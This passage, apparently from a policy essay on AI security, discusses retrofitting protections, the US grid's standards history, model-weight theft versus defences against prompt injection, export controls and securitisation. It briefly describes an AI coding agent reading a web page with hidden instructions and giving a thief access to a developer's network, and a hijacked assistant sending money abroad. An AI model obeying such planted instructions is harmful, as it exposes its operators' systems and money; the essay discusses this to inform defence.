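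A company that starts work on security late has to add protections to systems designed without them. It can add passwords and lists of approved software quickly, but other measures lose some of their value when added late. For example, a company whose data centre lacks SL4's hardware limits on outgoing data may have to rely on software limits until it can rebuild, and an intruder who takes over a computer may be able to switch those off.

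The EU code lets developers add protections in stages as a model's abilities grow. This avoids spending money on protections that weak models don't need, but it works only for protections that a developer can add as fast as abilities improve. If a developer waited until it had a dangerous model to order secure hardware, it would have the model before the hardware arrived.

Building early has its own risks. Engineers may design an expensive vault for a kind of chip that nobody uses three years later, or the attack they feared may never happen. As an illustration, suppose a company can shield a building from electronic eavesdropping for $50 million during construction or $200 million afterwards. It should install the shielding during construction if it thinks the chance of needing it is above 25%. The threshold would be lower if the company also counted the harm that spies could do before the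 retrofit was finished.

Brundage may also be too pessimistic. In January 2025 he hoped that experts were overestimating the time needed, as many had with Covid vaccines, though he admitted he had little basis for this hope. AI could help engineers design secure hardware, but it would probably do less to speed up manufacturing and construction.

### Whether rules fight the last incident

Rules often get support only after an incident, so one would expect them to guard mainly against a similar incident. The American electricity grid is a useful test of this because two large blackouts preceded its security rules.

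In 1965 a power failure in Ontario cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States. Investigators recommended voluntary reliability measures, which led to a new industry body, NERC. Mitch and colleagues report that some companies didn't fully follow its standards, and NERC asked Congress for stronger powers. In 2003 the grid had its largest blackout. Two years later Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which allowed NERC to penalise companies that broke its standards.

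Neither blackout was caused by an attack, but NERC's binding standards cover cyber and physical attacks on the grid as well as equipment failures. The blackouts helped determine when the industry got binding rules, without limiting those rules to similar incidents.

A review found that NERC's cybersecurity standards omitted some best practices that a leading standards organisation recommended. Security may have received less care than reliability, though the omissions might also have occurred because industries tend to write weaker standards for themselves.

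The grid's history suggests that it matters whether legislators respond to an incident with a single measure or with a lasting power to set standards. A law that only required a kill switch would do little about stolen weights. A regulator that Congress created because of an escaped model could later write rules on theft, even if no legislator was thinking about it at the time. This evidence comes from only one industry, and it isn't entirely encouraging, because it took 40 years and a second blackout to get from voluntary measures to binding ones.

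### Guarding laboratories or deployed systems

A regulator with broad powers would still have to choose what to protect first. Harriet Farlow, who founded an AI security company in Australia and used to work for the country's signals intelligence agency, worries that people increasingly use "AI security" to mean keeping China from stealing American companies' models. She thinks this draws attention away from weaknesses in the AI that millions of organisations already use.

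She argues that the two problems need different skills and defences. A guard at the developer's data centre can't stop prompt injection or data poisoning, or help a company that downloads a model with malicious code in it. Sometimes the owner of a flawed model has to accept the risk.

Farlow's company trains people to secure AI systems, so she has a commercial interest, but the laws partly support her view. The three states require a developer's plan to cover ten matters. One is the security of unreleased weights, and none is specifically about prompt injection. The EU's requirement to protect the most capable models already applies, but its requirement that high-risk systems withstand manipulation does not. However, the EU code calls for developers of the most capable models to make their safeguards robust against jailbreaks. Of the four approaches that Mitch and colleagues describe, approval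 for federal use comes closest to addressing Farlow's concern, because it is meant to make the models that agencies use resistant to manipulation as well as theft.

It is harder to show that work on protecting model weights crowds out work on manipulated models. A bank's security team will keep testing its chatbot even if Congress is worried about China. Crowding out is more likely with legislators' time and research grants, which are scarcer. Someone could test Farlow's claim by checking whether grants for research on manipulated models fell as spending on protecting weights rose.

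The main reply to her is that stolen weights defeat every other safeguard. Brundage writes that "you can't govern a technology if it won't sit in one place". A thief with a copy can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Let *s* be the share of a criminal's harmful requests that the developer's safeguards block, and *p* the chance that he can get a stolen copy with no safeguards. On average,

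share of harmful requests blocked = s × (1 − p)

The table applies this to two attackers, with illustrative numbers. In each case the safeguards block 90% of requests to begin with.

| Attacker | Blocked at first | If safeguards improve to 99% | If the chance of theft halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency, with a 30% chance of getting a copy | 63% | 69% | 77% |
| Ordinary fraudster, with a 2% chance | 88% | 97% | 89% |

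Preventing theft helps more than improving safeguards when the attacker is an intelligence agency, but less when the attacker is a fraudster. The reply to Farlow is therefore strong for attackers who could steal a model and much weaker for everyone else.

Keeping a model's weights secret protects only against people who want to misuse the model themselves. If someone hijacks a company's assistant and has it send money abroad, the company loses the money however well the developer guards the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so secrecy can't protect it, but a hospital that uses one still needs to defend it against prompt injection.

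The two problems also overlap inside AI companies. A developer may let an AI agent write code on the same network that holds its model weights. If the agent reads a web page with hidden instructions, it could give a thief access to the network. The EU code therefore counts AI systems among the insiders that a developer must guard against. A developer that applied Farlow's advice to its own agents would also protect its weights better.

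### AI as a national security matter

Concern about China has led both parties in Congress to support AI security. But politicians who treat an issue as a threat to national survival can use the threat to justify exceptional measures, a process known as securitisation. In AI, its main drawbacks are restrictions on customers, pressure on open-weight models and secrecy.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all customers worldwide. American companies that used the models to find flaws in their own software lost access to them too.

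Securitisation can produce drastic measures that leave the weights no safer. The directive treated the use of a model on Anthropic's servers as an export, although the weights did not move. It controlled who could use the models but did nothing directly to prevent theft, because a spy could try to steal the weights without applying for a licence.

Developers of open-weight models face a different pressure. If officials see a powerful model as a strategic asset, a company that publishes one may seem to be arming the country's rivals. Khawam points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can then work only at certain chokepoints. Chips might be one, because people need them to run a large model. But restrictions on publishing would hurt universities that want to study how models fail, and hospitals that want to run a model without sending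 patients' records to another company.

The EU code deals with open-weight models in a more limited way. Developers don't have to apply its protections against theft to a model less capable than one already available for download. This exemption is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. It also means each stronger open-weight release could exempt more closed models.

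Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether these rules work. All three states exempt companies' incident reports from their public records laws. State agencies will publish yearly summaries without company names, but there are so few frontier developers that the agencies may have to leave out a lot to keep the summaries anonymous. Companies may also remove sensitive details from the plans they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years.

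Governments had a similar dispute over encryption in the 1990s. The US government treated strong encryption as a military technology and limited its export, so American companies often sold weaker versions with 40-bit keys abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a computer trying a billion per second would find the right one within about 18 minutes. Officials also wanted a way to read encrypted messages when they had legal authority. Critics replied that criminals and foreign spies could exploit the same access.

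The government relaxed most of the export limits by 2000, but some software still supported the weak encryption they had required. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force some modern browsers and websites to use it. A policy meant to keep foreigners' communications readable was making Americans less secure 15 years after it ended. Something similar could happen with AI if a government demanded special access to every developer's models, because an attacker who obtained that access could reach them all.

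The comparison with encryption has limits. Encryption methods were public, and a competent programmer abroad could write software that used them. A frontier model is expensive to train, and its weights can stay in a few guarded buildings, so a government has a better chance of controlling them until someone steals or publishes them. Encryption also mainly protects its users, while a powerful model can help its users attack others.

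Supporters of exceptional measures can add that it is easier to correct rules that are too strict than rules that are too lax. The government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models within three weeks, but nobody can recall stolen weights. Some defences, such as intelligence on foreign spies, also require a government. Mitch and colleagues think that strict, government-led rules may be warranted if frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, and that lighter ones may be enough if the risks are more modest.

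This is a good defence of government help and of binding security standards for the most capable models, but a weaker one of broad limits on who may use or publish AI, because those limits can do a lot of damage before anyone corrects them. Legislators could reduce the danger by giving exceptional powers an expiry date, but that can also end useful rules. The government's authority to enforce security at high-risk chemical plants expired in 2023, although more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of one. A law on AI security could lapse the same way if Congress is occupied with other problems when the law comes up for renewal.
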